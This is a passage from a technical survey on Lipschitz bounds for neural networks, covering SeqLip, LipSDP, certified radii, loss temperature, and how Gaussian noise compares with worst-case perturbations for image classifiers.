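Rescaling is the most serious problem for comparing networks by their layer-wise bounds. For any positive number α, ReLU(αx) = α·ReLU(x), so dividing a unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the network's output unchanged. In the two-layer network of the previous section, doing this to the second hidden unit raises the bound from 2.83 to 2,828. Kuang and colleagues state the general result that any ReLU network has an equivalent one with an arbitrarily large layer-wise bound.

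Rescaling can also lower the bound. On a three-layer MNIST network with 100 units per layer, Kuang and colleagues searched for the scaling with the smallest product and reduced it from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. A more elaborate method, ECLipsE, reached 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds, so rescaling alone achieved more than half of ECLipsE's improvement. The search would not improve the bound for |x|, because no scaling of its two units brings the product below 2.

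### Searching over masks: SeqLip

Better estimates have to take the masks into account, and a layer of 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two weight matrices. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it for every such network in polynomial time. In their proof, choosing the worst mask amounts to maximising a convex quadratic function over the corners of a cube, a problem already known to be hard.

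Their method, SeqLip, makes two simplifications. It allows every mask, including those that no input produces, and it chooses each mask separately. To separate the masks, it writes each weight matrix as a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation. An inner matrix has a mask on either side, so SeqLip assigns the square root of its stretch to each mask. The Jacobian is then a product of n − 1 pieces, each containing one mask. SeqLip finds the mask that gives each piece its largest norm and multiplies these norms together. For |x| there is one piece, whose norm is |d₁ − d₂| for mask entries d₁ and d₂. The largest value is 1, which is the exact constant, and SeqLip also gives 1 for the stack of ten.

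SeqLip tightens the layer-wise bound more when neighbouring layers are more misaligned. In an idealised case, where every matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random relative to each other, each mask cuts the bound by a factor of about π. Five matrices have four masks between them, so together the masks cut the bound by a factor of about 97.

Trained networks gave smaller gains. Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, small enough for a grid search over the inputs to find the true constant almost exactly.

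| Layers | Layer-wise bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The layer-wise bound is about 5 times too large with four layers and more than 1,100 times too large with ten. SeqLip's estimate for the ten-layer network is 8 times smaller but still 144 times too large. For AlexNet, SeqLip lowered the estimate from 36 million to 5.5 million. The lower figure isn't a strict bound, because for large layers the calculation used only the 200 largest singular values of each matrix and a greedy search that can miss the worst mask.

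### A bound by semidefinite programming: LipSDP

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the search over masks. Their method, LipSDP, relies on a property that ReLU has for every pair of inputs. If a unit's input changes by u, its output changes by some v between 0 and u, so v(u − v) ≥ 0.

For a network with one hidden layer, let the input change by Δx. The hidden units' inputs change by u = W₁Δx, their outputs by some vector v, and the scores by W₂v. Give each hidden unit a weight λᵢ ≥ 0, and look for the smallest L² for which some choice of weights satisfies

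L²‖Δx‖² − ‖W₂v‖² ≥ 2 Σ λᵢvᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) for all Δx and v.

For any change that can occur in the network, the right-hand side is zero or more, so the left-hand side is too. The scores therefore move at most L times as far as the input. Finding the smallest L² is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem over matrices that standard software can solve to its global optimum.

With |x| the calculation fits on a line. Here u = (Δx, −Δx) and the output changes by v₁ + v₂. Set both weights and L² to 1. The left-hand side minus the right-hand side is then

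Δx² − (v₁ + v₂)² − 2v₁(Δx − v₁) − 2v₂(−Δx − v₂) = (Δx − v₁ + v₂)²,

which is never negative. LipSDP therefore certifies a constant of 1, the exact value. But the biases play no part in the program, so it also gives 1 for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − b) at every b, including b = 0, where the function is constant.

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer has one weight per layer, LipSDP-Neuron has one per unit, and LipSDP-Network adds a weight for every pair of units to get the tightest bound. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) shows that LipSDP-Network is wrong, using a counterexample with two hidden tanh units, tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5. This function's steepest slope is about 0.93, but LipSDP-Network would certify any positive number, however small, as its Lipschitz constant.

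The error is in the inequality for pairs, which requires the difference between two units' output changes to lie between 0 and the difference between their input changes. Suppose one ReLU unit's input rises from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1. The first input rises by 0.5 more than the second, but the first unit's output stays at 0 while the second's rises by 1. The difference in output changes is −1, outside the range from 0 to 0.5. Pauli and colleagues restore the guarantee by using LipSDP-Neuron, which drops the pairs and keeps one weight per unit. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) makes the same restriction for the same reason.

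The other difficulty is computation time. On networks with one hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for 500 units and more than 12 minutes for 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues bounded a network of 500 layers and 50,000 units in about 12 minutes, or 4 with LipSDP-Layer, but they had to split it into blocks of five layers and multiply the blocks' bounds. Multiplying across blocks overstates the constant in the same way as multiplying across single layers does in the layer-wise bound.

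They judged their bounds to be almost exact on MNIST networks because the results were close to the norm of Wₙ…W₁, the product of the weight matrices without masks. They treated this norm as a lower bound on the true constant, but for some ReLU networks it exceeds the true constant. In the dead-unit example, the norm is a million and the true constant is 0. There is solid evidence that LipSDP improves on the layer-wise bound, but weaker evidence that it is nearly exact.

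Later methods mostly reduce the amount of computation. ECLipsE, from 2024, splits the large program into a sequence of small ones, one per layer, so the work grows in proportion to depth. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) reports that ECLipsE's bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's, and that another variant, EP-LipSDP, keeps LipSDP's optimal bound by recasting the program as an eigenvalue problem. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes the exact constant of networks made of linear pieces. It divides the problem into cases, calculates upper and lower limits for each, and discards cases that cannot contain the maximum. Its tests included small networks trained to reproduce the absolute value function. The hardness result still applies, so the running time can increase sharply on larger networks.

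### Global constants, local constants and slopes on data

All the estimates so far concern the *global* constant, which covers every possible input, including images of pure static. A *local* constant covers only pairs of inputs within a chosen region, such as a ball around one photograph. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has a global constant of 1, but its local constant between 4 and 6 is 0. A still simpler quantity is the largest local slope at the inputs in a data set. For a ball or other convex region that contains the data,

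largest slope on the data ≤ local constant ≤ global constant ≤ layer-wise bound.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute upper bounds on local Lipschitz constants. Within a small ball, many ReLU units stay on or stay off, so their slopes are fixed at 1 or 0. Only the units that might switch need the full range from 0 to 1. The algorithm passes these narrower ranges from layer to layer, and its computation grows in proportion to depth. As Xu and Sivaranjani shrank the ball, their bound approached the norm of the Jacobian at its centre, which is the smallest value a valid upper bound could have.

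The largest slope measured on data is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. It guarantees nothing about other inputs, but it does limit how much the layer-wise upper bound can overstate that constant. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked both bounds during training. In a network with one hidden layer of 256 units, trained on short one-dimensional versions of the MNIST digits, the largest slope on the training data grew 63-fold and the layer-wise bound 66-fold. Khromov and Singh describe the two as diverging, which is true of their difference, but these figures imply that their ratio hardly changed. With 65,536 units, the slope grew 40-fold and the layer-wise bound only tenfold, so the ratio of the bound to the slope shrank.

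Khromov and Singh studied ResNet-50, a deep network, trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. They found that the layer-wise bound was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope on 200,000 images. The bound was already around 10²⁷ before training. According to their fitted curves, it grew about twentyfold between epochs 60 and 90, while the steepest slope grew by roughly a fifth.

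The true constant could in principle lie anywhere in that gap, so they looked for steeper places:

- In a classifier with two inputs, the steepest slope on the training data was 135.8. A million points spread over the whole input square raised it to 144.2, against a layer-wise bound of 389.1.
- For ResNet-18, they took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the steepest slopes and averaged them in pairs. The slopes at the new points were larger overall, but by less than a factor of 2.
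- Adversarial perturbations of CIFAR-10 images changed the largest slope by a few per cent, sometimes downwards.
- Adding Gaussian noise to the one-dimensional digits made no significant difference to it.

Khromov and Singh explain the pattern by noting that their two-input network is steepest near the boundary between classes, and that training examples lie close to such boundaries. Their searches make it likely that slopes around realistic inputs are close to those on the data. The searches are weaker evidence about the global constant, because a million points can cover a square but not a space of 150,528 dimensions, the size of an ImageNet input, and the adversarial perturbations were chosen to cause errors rather than to find steep places. Even the measurement on data requires a lot of computation, since computing the Jacobian at all 1.2 million training images takes almost as much as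 training ResNet-50 once.

### Networks with random weights

Theory gives a cleaner comparison for untrained networks, whose weights are random. Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) studied ReLU networks with d inputs, one output and a common weight initialization in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*. With one hidden layer, the true constant is within a fixed factor of √d. For deeper networks, their upper bound grew exponentially with depth while their lower bound did not, so how the true constant grows with depth remained open.

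Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, determined the true Lipschitz constant, up to a fixed factor, for very wide random networks without biases. With L hidden layers, it is √(d(1 + ln L)) with high probability. Going from one hidden layer to ten multiplies this expression by 1.8, but it multiplies the layer-wise bound by around 11,600, because it adds nine square weight matrices that each have a spectral norm of about 2.83.

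This is because each layer, on average, preserves the length of a typical vector: ReLU removes about half of the squared length, and the weights are scaled to make up for it. Each matrix stretches one direction by 2.83, but the matrices are independent, so a change that lines up with the most-stretched direction of one matrix has no tendency to line up with that of the next.

With random biases, Dirksen and colleagues' upper bound grows with the square root of the depth, which is much slower than exponential growth. For wide tanh networks, Dick, Feischl and Zehetgruber (2026) prove in *High Probability Derivative Bounds for Random Tanh Neural Networks on a Hypercube* that the Lipschitz constant over inputs between 0 and 1 has an upper bound that does not grow with depth.

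These theorems show that the layer-wise bound can grow exponentially while the constant itself barely grows. However, they require enormous widths. The matching limits for ReLU need a width of order d·L⁶·(1 + ln L), which for ten layers is millions of times the number of inputs. The theorems also describe networks at the start of training, and Khromov and Singh's measurements show that training can make a network many times steeper.

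### Comparing networks by their bounds

A large layer-wise bound is therefore poor evidence that a network is fragile. The estimates for AlexNet and ResNet-50 make Shalizi's objection to Szegedy and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples more plausible.

Ranking networks by their layer-wise bounds can put them in the wrong order, even when every bound is valid. The line 3x has a bound of 3 and the stack of ten absolute-value networks has a bound of 1,024, but the line is three times as steep. The same error can occur with two trained networks that have different depths or differently scaled weights. A fairer comparison would use LipSDP-Neuron, whose result doesn't depend on how the units are scaled, or local bounds around the inputs of interest.

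The layer-wise bound may be less loose for networks trained with it as a constraint than for ordinary networks. Kuang and colleagues argue that a suitable architecture and training method can remove much of the looseness. They replaced ReLU with paired sine and cosine units, which preserve the length of every small change, and trained the networks under a fixed layer-wise bound. For most of the bounds they tested on classification, these networks reached a lower loss than networks built with the more elaborate semidefinite methods.

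## When a small output shift leaves the label unchanged

A Lipschitz bound limits how far noise can move the scores. Whether the label changes also depends on the highest score's lead over the second highest. If noise shifts each score by 0.3, the label stays the same when that lead was 2 but may change when it was 0.1.

### The margin and the certified radius

The *margin* M of a class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. The predicted class has a positive margin (unless there is a tie), and the label can change only if a perturbation reduces that margin to zero.

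Suppose a network predicts class c. A perturbation δ changes the score of c by a and the score of some other class j by b. The Lipschitz constant covers the whole list of scores, so

a² + b² ≤ (L‖δ‖)².

The lead of c over j changes by a − b. Since (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)², the change in the lead is at most √2 · L‖δ‖. The worst case occurs when one score falls by exactly as much as the other rises. Each then moves by L‖δ‖/√2, and the two movements add up to √2 · L‖δ‖. The lead over every other class was at least M to begin with, so the label cannot change while

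‖δ‖ < M / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is a *certified radius*, a distance within which no perturbation of this input can change the label. An upper bound on L also gives a valid radius, but a smaller one.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first guarantees of this kind for individual inputs. They divided each lead by the steepest slope of the difference between the two scores within a ball around the input. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derived the formula above, which takes little compute to apply to large networks because it needs only one constant for the whole network. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, gave a shorter proof of the local version and extended it to ReLU networks. They illustrated it with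 a graph of the lead against distance. If the lead cannot fall faster than a line of known slope, it cannot reach zero before that line does.

The factor √2 applies when a single constant covers all the scores together. If each score separately has constant L, one can fall by L‖δ‖ while another rises by L‖δ‖, so the radius is M/(2L). Qian and Wegman (2018), in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, nevertheless recommend bounding the scores separately because this makes large margins easier to reach.

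The factor is also 2 when distance is the largest coordinate difference. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) instead prints the condition M > Lε/2 for perturbations of size ε, which would make the radius four times too large. For example, if the scores are x and −x, then L is 1 and the margin at x = 0.3 is 0.6. The printed condition would certify a radius of 1.2, but the label changes at x = 0, which is 0.3 away.

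*Certified accuracy* at radius r is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least r. Experiments on CIFAR-10 often use r = 36/255, or about 0.14, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. For a 1-Lipschitz network, an image counts only if the score of its true class exceeds every other score by at least 0.2. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on accuracy under any perturbation of that size, while attacks provide an upper limit because they may miss the worst perturbation. The guarantee also covers random noise if the noise vector is no longer than the radius, but Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5, some 40 times this radius.

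All of this depends on a valid upper bound for L. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of one certification program uncovered exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although an even larger share had adversarial examples within that distance.

### A radius of 0.1 and a boundary 0.4 away

The two-layer network from earlier has L = 2√2 ≈ 2.83. At the input (0.65, 0.6), its hidden units output 1.3 and 0.3, and its scores are 1.5 and 1.1. The margin is 0.4 and √2 · L is 4, so the certified radius is 0.4 / 4 = 0.1.

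The actual boundary is four times as far away. When the second input x₂ is positive, the first score minus the second is x₂ − 0.2, which does not depend on the first input. The label therefore changes where x₂ = 0.2, at a distance of 0.4.

The gap arises because L reflects the scores' sensitivity to the first input, where it is greatest, but raising that input raises both scores equally and leaves the lead unchanged. Only the second input affects the lead, and the scores are a quarter as sensitive to it. Raising it by 0.1 raises one score by 0.05 and lowers the other by 0.05. This is the worst case that the √2 allows for, so the √2 adds nothing to the gap.

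Directly bounding the difference between the scores removes the gap. Near this input the difference has slope 1, which gives a radius of 0.4/1 = 0.4. Hein and Andriushchenko prove that their guarantee is exact for linear classifiers, and it is exact here because the score difference is linear around this input.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also proposed a refinement that takes less computation, which replaces the last layer's spectral norm and the √2 with the distance between the two classes' rows of weights. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) uses the same refinement for networks that are 1-Lipschitz up to the last layer. It makes no difference in the worked network, because the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 2 apart, the first layer has constant 2, and the product is again 4. However, the certificate can depend on how the weights are scaled even when the classifier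 stays the same. If the second hidden unit's incoming weights are multiplied by 4 and its outgoing weights are divided by 4, the network computes the same function, but the rows are 0.5 apart and the radius becomes 0.4.

On a small network for 28 × 28 images, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated what causes the gap between the certified radius and the distance at which an attack succeeds. With ordinary training, the upper bound on L was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Using the steepest slope near each image instead would have enlarged the radius by only another factor of 1.13, leaving a factor of 1.8 between that radius and the attack distance. Most of the gap therefore came from the layer-wise bound. After training designed to enlarge the certified radius, the three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. This is slightly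 more than 0.97, the median distance at which the attack succeeded against the ordinary network.

### Dividing every score by a constant

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, point out that any network can be made 1-Lipschitz without changing its labels. If a network g has constant L, then g/L has constant 1. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so g and g/L have the same boundary and accuracy, and make the same errors under any kind of noise.

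For example, dividing the worked network's scores by 100 lowers L from 2.83 to 0.0283. At (0.65, 0.6), the scores become 0.015 and 0.011, so the margin also falls, from 0.4 to 0.004, and the certified radius is still 0.1. Dividing by a million would lower L further and still not affect the label.

A small Lipschitz constant alone is therefore not evidence that a network will make few misclassifications. Whether a small change in the scores changes the label depends on the size of that change relative to the margin, which the ratio M/L takes into account. A large margin alone is not sufficient evidence either. Brau and colleagues show a 56-layer residual network whose margin at one CIFAR-10 image was 10.2 but fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz classifier had a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image.

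A large M/L proves that an input is far from the boundary, but a small one may only mean that the bound on L is loose or that the network is steep somewhere else. Hein and Andriushchenko considered this a basic weakness of global constants. In their view, an ideal robust classifier has nearly constant scores within each class and sharp transitions between classes, so the transitions determine L. But a network can make the same decisions without sharp transitions, because more gradual scores can produce the same boundary. For two classes, the score can be the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. This function has Lipschitz constant 1, and Béthune and colleagues note that its certified radius at every input is exactly the distance to the boundary.

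### Why a limit during training still matters

The rescaling argument applies to a network that has finished training. Limiting L during training leads to a different network, because the training loss depends on the size of the scores.

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the softmax probability of the true class. With two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−M)), where M is the margin of the true class. If two training inputs, −1 and 1, belong to different classes and a classifier's margin at both is its weight w, the boundary is at zero for every positive w. Raising w from 1 to 10 still cuts the loss from 0.31 to 0.00005, so training keeps raising w. Béthune and colleagues prove more generally that an unconstrained network can drive this loss to zero only if its Lipschitz constant grows without limit. In their MNIST experiment, the largest spectral norm in a network grew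 fivefold over 25 passes through the data while accuracy stayed around 99%.

If L cannot exceed 1, the network can no longer easily reduce its loss by making its scores larger. Two correctly classified inputs from different classes, a distance d apart, cannot have certified radii that add up to more than d, because the two balls would overlap and a point in the overlap would need both labels. Their margins can therefore add up to at most √2 · L · d. Enlarging the margin at one input may mean shrinking it at another, or misclassifying that input.

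The *temperature* τ of the loss affects which inputs receive the margin. It multiplies every score before softmax, in training only. With two classes, the influence of a training example on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(τM)). Compare an example with margin 0.1 and one with margin 1:

- At τ = 1, the example with the larger margin still has more than half the influence of the other, so training goes on enlarging margins that are already comfortable, even if a few awkward examples end up on the wrong side.
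- At τ = 10, it has about 1/5,900 of the influence. Training then depends almost entirely on examples that are misclassified or close to the boundary, which favours accuracy over large margins.

Multiplying the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by 8 gives an 8-Lipschitz network, so training with L = 1 and τ = 8 is the same problem as training with L = 8 and τ = 1, and only the product of L and τ matters. Some papers divide by the temperature instead, so in those papers a higher temperature favours robustness. The method also applies to other tasks. *LipSSD* (2026) uses it to balance accuracy and robustness in a network that locates objects in images.

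The appendix of *Pay attention to your loss* shows how large the effect is for small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

| τ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Certified accuracy at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 23.1% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 30.4% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 29.7% |

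The networks have the same limit on L, but their clean error ranges from 37% to 59%. At τ = 8, about half of the correct predictions have a certified radius of at least 36/255. At τ = 0.25, about nine in ten do, but far fewer predictions are correct. Lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.25 makes all three figures worse.

Other losses include the desired margin explicitly. The hinge loss, max(0, m − M), is zero once the true class leads by m, so setting m = √2 · L · r trains the network toward a certified radius of r. Tsuzuku and colleagues do something similar with cross-entropy by adding √2 · L · r to every wrong class's score during training. They recalculate L from the current weights, so multiplying all the scores by ten also multiplies the added term by ten and cannot make an uncertified example certified. They warn that a larger r does not always improve accuracy on noisy inputs. If r is extremely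 large, the best solution is to give every input the same label.

Minimising L alongside the usual loss is less reliable. *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* (2023) finds that this can leave training examples too close to the boundary, because the loss assumes a fixed scale for the scores. It proposes a loss whose scale depends on the desired margin width. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) argues that networks with a small L have too little capacity to give every training example a large margin. Its loss reduces the influence of examples whose margins are already larger than necessary.

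*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) compares setting a Lipschitz limit L during training with rescaling the scores afterwards, as ways to make a network's softmax probabilities match how often it is right. For a trained 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10, the best match came from multiplying the scores by about 1.85, which changes no label and no certified radius. Among networks trained separately under different limits, the best match came at L ≈ 32. That network also classified 86.7% of clean images correctly, against 63.1% for the 1-Lipschitz one. Changing the limit during training changed what the network learned, which rescaling a trained network cannot do.

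### A certificate for a wrong label

The formula M/(√2 L) uses the margin of the predicted class, not the true class. If the input (0.65, 0.6) belongs to the second class, the network in the worked example misclassifies it, but the certified radius is still 0.1. The certificate then guarantees that every input within that distance gets the same wrong label. Brau and colleagues add that certifying correctness would require the true label at prediction time, when it is unknown. Certified accuracy avoids this problem only because it is computed on a test set with known labels.

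*Pay attention to your loss* reports an extreme case, in which a 1-Lipschitz network was trained on randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The network learned 99.8% of the labels, and for 91% of the training images it gave the assigned label with a certified radius of at least 36/255. Its accuracy on new images was 1%, the same as guessing. The network can have such certificates because the training images are far enough apart for each to have its own region, whatever its label.

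### Fewer flips and more errors

Networks A and B in the earlier table showed that a network can have fewer label flips than another but more errors under noise. A constraint can cause this by raising the clean error. In an example from Béthune and colleagues, each of two classes consists of a large cluster and a small one, and the network trained at a low temperature ignored the small clusters.

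In a similar hypothetical case, one number describes each of 100 images. Sixty dogs are at 0, thirty cats are at 4, and ten cats in an unusual pose are at −1. A classifier that returns "cat" below −0.5 and above 2, and "dog" in between, gets all 100 right, but the dogs and the unusual cats are only 0.5 from a boundary.

Now suppose the classifier is trained to give as many images as possible a certified radius of 1. The dogs and the unusual cats are 1 apart, so both groups cannot have that radius. Because there are more dogs, the best classifier returns "cat" only above 2. It misclassifies the ten unusual cats, and the other 90 images are 2 from the boundary. Both classifiers can have L = 1 if each uses the signed distance to its boundary as the score.

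| Expected number out of 100 | Accurate classifier | Large-radius classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the clean image | 0 | 10 |
| Label flips at σ = 0.4 | 7.4 | almost 0 |
| **Wrong under noise at σ = 0.4** | **7.4** | **10** |
| Label flips at σ = 0.5 | 11.1 | almost 0 |
| **Wrong under noise at σ = 0.5** | **11.1** | **10** |

At σ = 0.4, each of the 70 images near the lower boundary has a 10.6% chance of crossing it because of noise, which gives 7.4 flips on average. The large-radius classifier has almost no flips at either noise level, but it makes more errors than the other classifier at σ = 0.4 and fewer at σ = 0.5.

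Chiron and colleagues measured the same trade-off on CIFAR-10, using adversarial perturbations of size up to 0.5 instead of random noise. When they tightened the limit from L = 128 to L = 4, the clean error rose from 11% to 22%, but the error under attack fell from 67% to 48%. When they tightened it to L = 1, the share of images that the attack turned from right to wrong fell from 26% to 16%, but the clean error rose to 37% and the total error under attack rose to 53%.

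## Why Gaussian noise differs from the worst-case perturbation

A certified radius guarantees that no shorter perturbation, in any direction, changes the network's prediction. Gaussian noise on an image is usually dozens of times longer than the radii that networks achieve, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Such noise often doesn't change the prediction anyway, because only a small component of it points towards the decision boundary. Whether that component causes an error depends on the shape of the boundary, which can differ greatly between networks with the same Lipschitz constant and margin.

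### The length of a noise vector

Let η be Gaussian noise of level σ on an input with d coordinates. The squared length of η is the sum of its squared coordinates, each of which averages σ², so the sum averages dσ². By the law of large numbers, the ratio of the sum to dσ² tends to 1 as d grows (the textbook *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) gives the proof). For large d, a typical noise vector therefore has a length close to σ√d.

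The length of the noise vector varies little from one draw to the next. For large d, its standard deviation is about σ/√2, regardless of d. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072 and σ = 0.1, the typical length is 5.54, and about 95% of draws fall between 5.40 and 5.68. The noisy copies of an image therefore lie near the surface of a sphere centred on it. Almost none lie near the centre, even though zero is the most likely value for each coordinate of the noise.

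Typical Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 is 39 times as long as the usual CIFAR-10 certified radius of 36/255, or about 0.141. The chance that a draw falls inside this radius is below 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰. Typical noise would fit inside only if σ were at most 0.0025, which is less than one step on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. A certificate that covered nearly all noise at σ = 0.1 would need a radius of about 5.7. Two images with different labels could both have that radius only if they were at least 11.4 apart.

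### A flat boundary

Suppose the boundary near an image is a plane at distance r, so that the errors fill a *half-space*, everything on the far side of the plane. Let u be the vector of length 1 that points from the image straight at the plane. Noise crosses the plane when its component in that direction, u·η, is greater than r. The component is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, and the squares of the weights add up to 1, so it is normal with standard deviation σ. The probability of a label flip is therefore

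P(u·η > r) = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

For r = 36/255 and σ = 0.1, this probability is Φ(−1.41), or about 7.9%. Halving the noise level reduces it to 0.24%, and doubling it raises it to 24%. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, because extra dimensions lengthen the noise only in directions parallel to the plane. A noise vector of length 5.54 typically moves the image only about 0.1 towards or away from the plane, which is 1.8% of the vector's length. An adversarial perturbation points directly at the plane, so it moves the image towards the plane by its full length.

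### Random directions and the factor √d

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes. If the decision boundary is a plane at distance r with unit normal u, a line through the image in the unit direction v meets it at distance r/|u·v|. For a random v in d dimensions, |u·v| is typically about 1/√d, so the line crosses the boundary roughly r√d away (the median is 1.48 r√d). For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

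Fawzi and colleagues also considered an adversary who can choose any perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. The nearest error in the subspace is about r√(d/m) away, where r is the distance to the nearest error overall and d is the number of input dimensions. With only 1% of the dimensions, the adversary needs a perturbation just about ten times as long as the shortest one overall. Noise that is mostly random can therefore still be dangerous if someone controls a small part of it. To demonstrate this, they added faint copies of a few words to a photograph. They set the positions and sizes of the words at random and chose only their strengths to cause an error. A network mislabelled the result as "pineapple".

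A neural network's decision boundary is usually curved. Fawzi and colleagues define its curvature as at most 1/R if, at every point on the boundary, a ball of radius R can touch it from either side without crossing it. They prove that the √(d/m) rule still holds, up to constant factors, if r/R is less than a constant times m/d. This condition applies to the boundary between each pair of classes separately, because the corners where three classes meet are sharp even in a linear classifier.

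This example shows why the condition gets stricter as d grows. Suppose the inputs that share an image's label form a ball of radius 100 in 3,072 dimensions, and the image is 0.141 inside the surface. Near the image, the surface looks flat in any two-dimensional cross-section, but noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.54 and runs almost entirely parallel to the surface. Over that distance the surface curves inwards by 5.54²/(2 × 100) ≈ 0.154, which is more than the image's distance from it. The label therefore changes in 55% of draws, against 7.9% for a plane at the same distance. If the misclassified inputs fill the ball instead and the image is 0.141 outside it, the label changes in only 0.16% of draws.

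The inward shift is dσ²/(2R), so R must grow in proportion to d to keep the shift small. Bending in only a few directions does much less harm, since little of the noise's length lies in any few directions. The theorem allows for the worst case and is very demanding. For one random direction on a CIFAR-10 image and a guarantee with 80% probability, its constants require R to be about 17 million times r. Most of that figure comes from one loose constant, but without it R would still have to be about 15,000 times r.

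The rule was more accurate in experiments than the theorem's conditions would suggest. Fawzi and colleagues tested small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones on ImageNet, using 1,000 images per network and an attack to estimate the distance to the nearest error. In random subspaces with a hundredth of the dimensions, that distance was on average 1.04 to 1.10 times what r√(d/m) predicts. They reported no measurements in smaller subspaces, so the results don't test a single random direction, where the curvature condition is strictest. The boundary looked nearly flat in two-dimensional plots, but such plots can't rule out a slight bend in thousands of directions, as in the ball of radius 100.

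The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) also reports that the decision boundary looks far from a typical image in most random cross-sections, and that only noise of very large variance fools most networks.

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the single random direction with noise distributions. It measures how large the noise must be to change the label in a chosen share of draws. For a flat decision boundary and a share of 15%, the paper proves that the typical noise length is between about ½√d and 2√d times the distance to the boundary. The half-space formula gives the exact factor, 0.96√d.

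For other boundaries, Franceschi and colleagues require the boundary to stay between two parallel planes, at distances (1 − γ)r and (1 + γ)r from the image, at least as far out as the noise reaches. The lower limit on the noise length is then multiplied by 1 − γ and the upper limit by 1 + γ. Unlike the 2016 theorem, theirs doesn't require a smooth boundary, so it also applies to ReLU networks, whose boundaries have corners. The condition need only hold with high probability. The ball of radius 100 fails it because its surface bends by more than r within the reach of the noise.

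The extension also covers noise whose coordinates differ in variance or depend on one another. For a flat boundary, only the variance in the direction u matters, so the flip probability is Φ(−r/s), where s is the standard deviation of u·η. If all the variance lay in that direction, s would be σ√d, and random noise would no longer be less harmful than an adversarial perturbation of similar size.

Franceschi and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise to only the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet photographs. The noise length that changed the label in 15% of draws was mostly between ½√d and 2√d times the distance to the boundary of VGG-19, a deep convolutional network. Photographs with many white pixels sometimes tolerated more noise than the upper limit. They attribute this to white pixels often being in the background, so that the direction of the boundary is not random relative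 to them. In another test, with noise drawn uniformly from a ball, they fitted one constant on a linear MNIST classifier and used it unchanged to predict VGG-19's tolerance accurately. This is good evidence that √d scaling applies well beyond linear models, at least for networks of that generation.

### Two margins with the same constant

The shape of the boundary can matter more than its distance. Compare two margins, written as functions of the noise:

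- the half-space, r − u·η, which falls only when the noise moves towards the plane;
- the cone, r − ‖η‖, which falls by the same amount in every direction.

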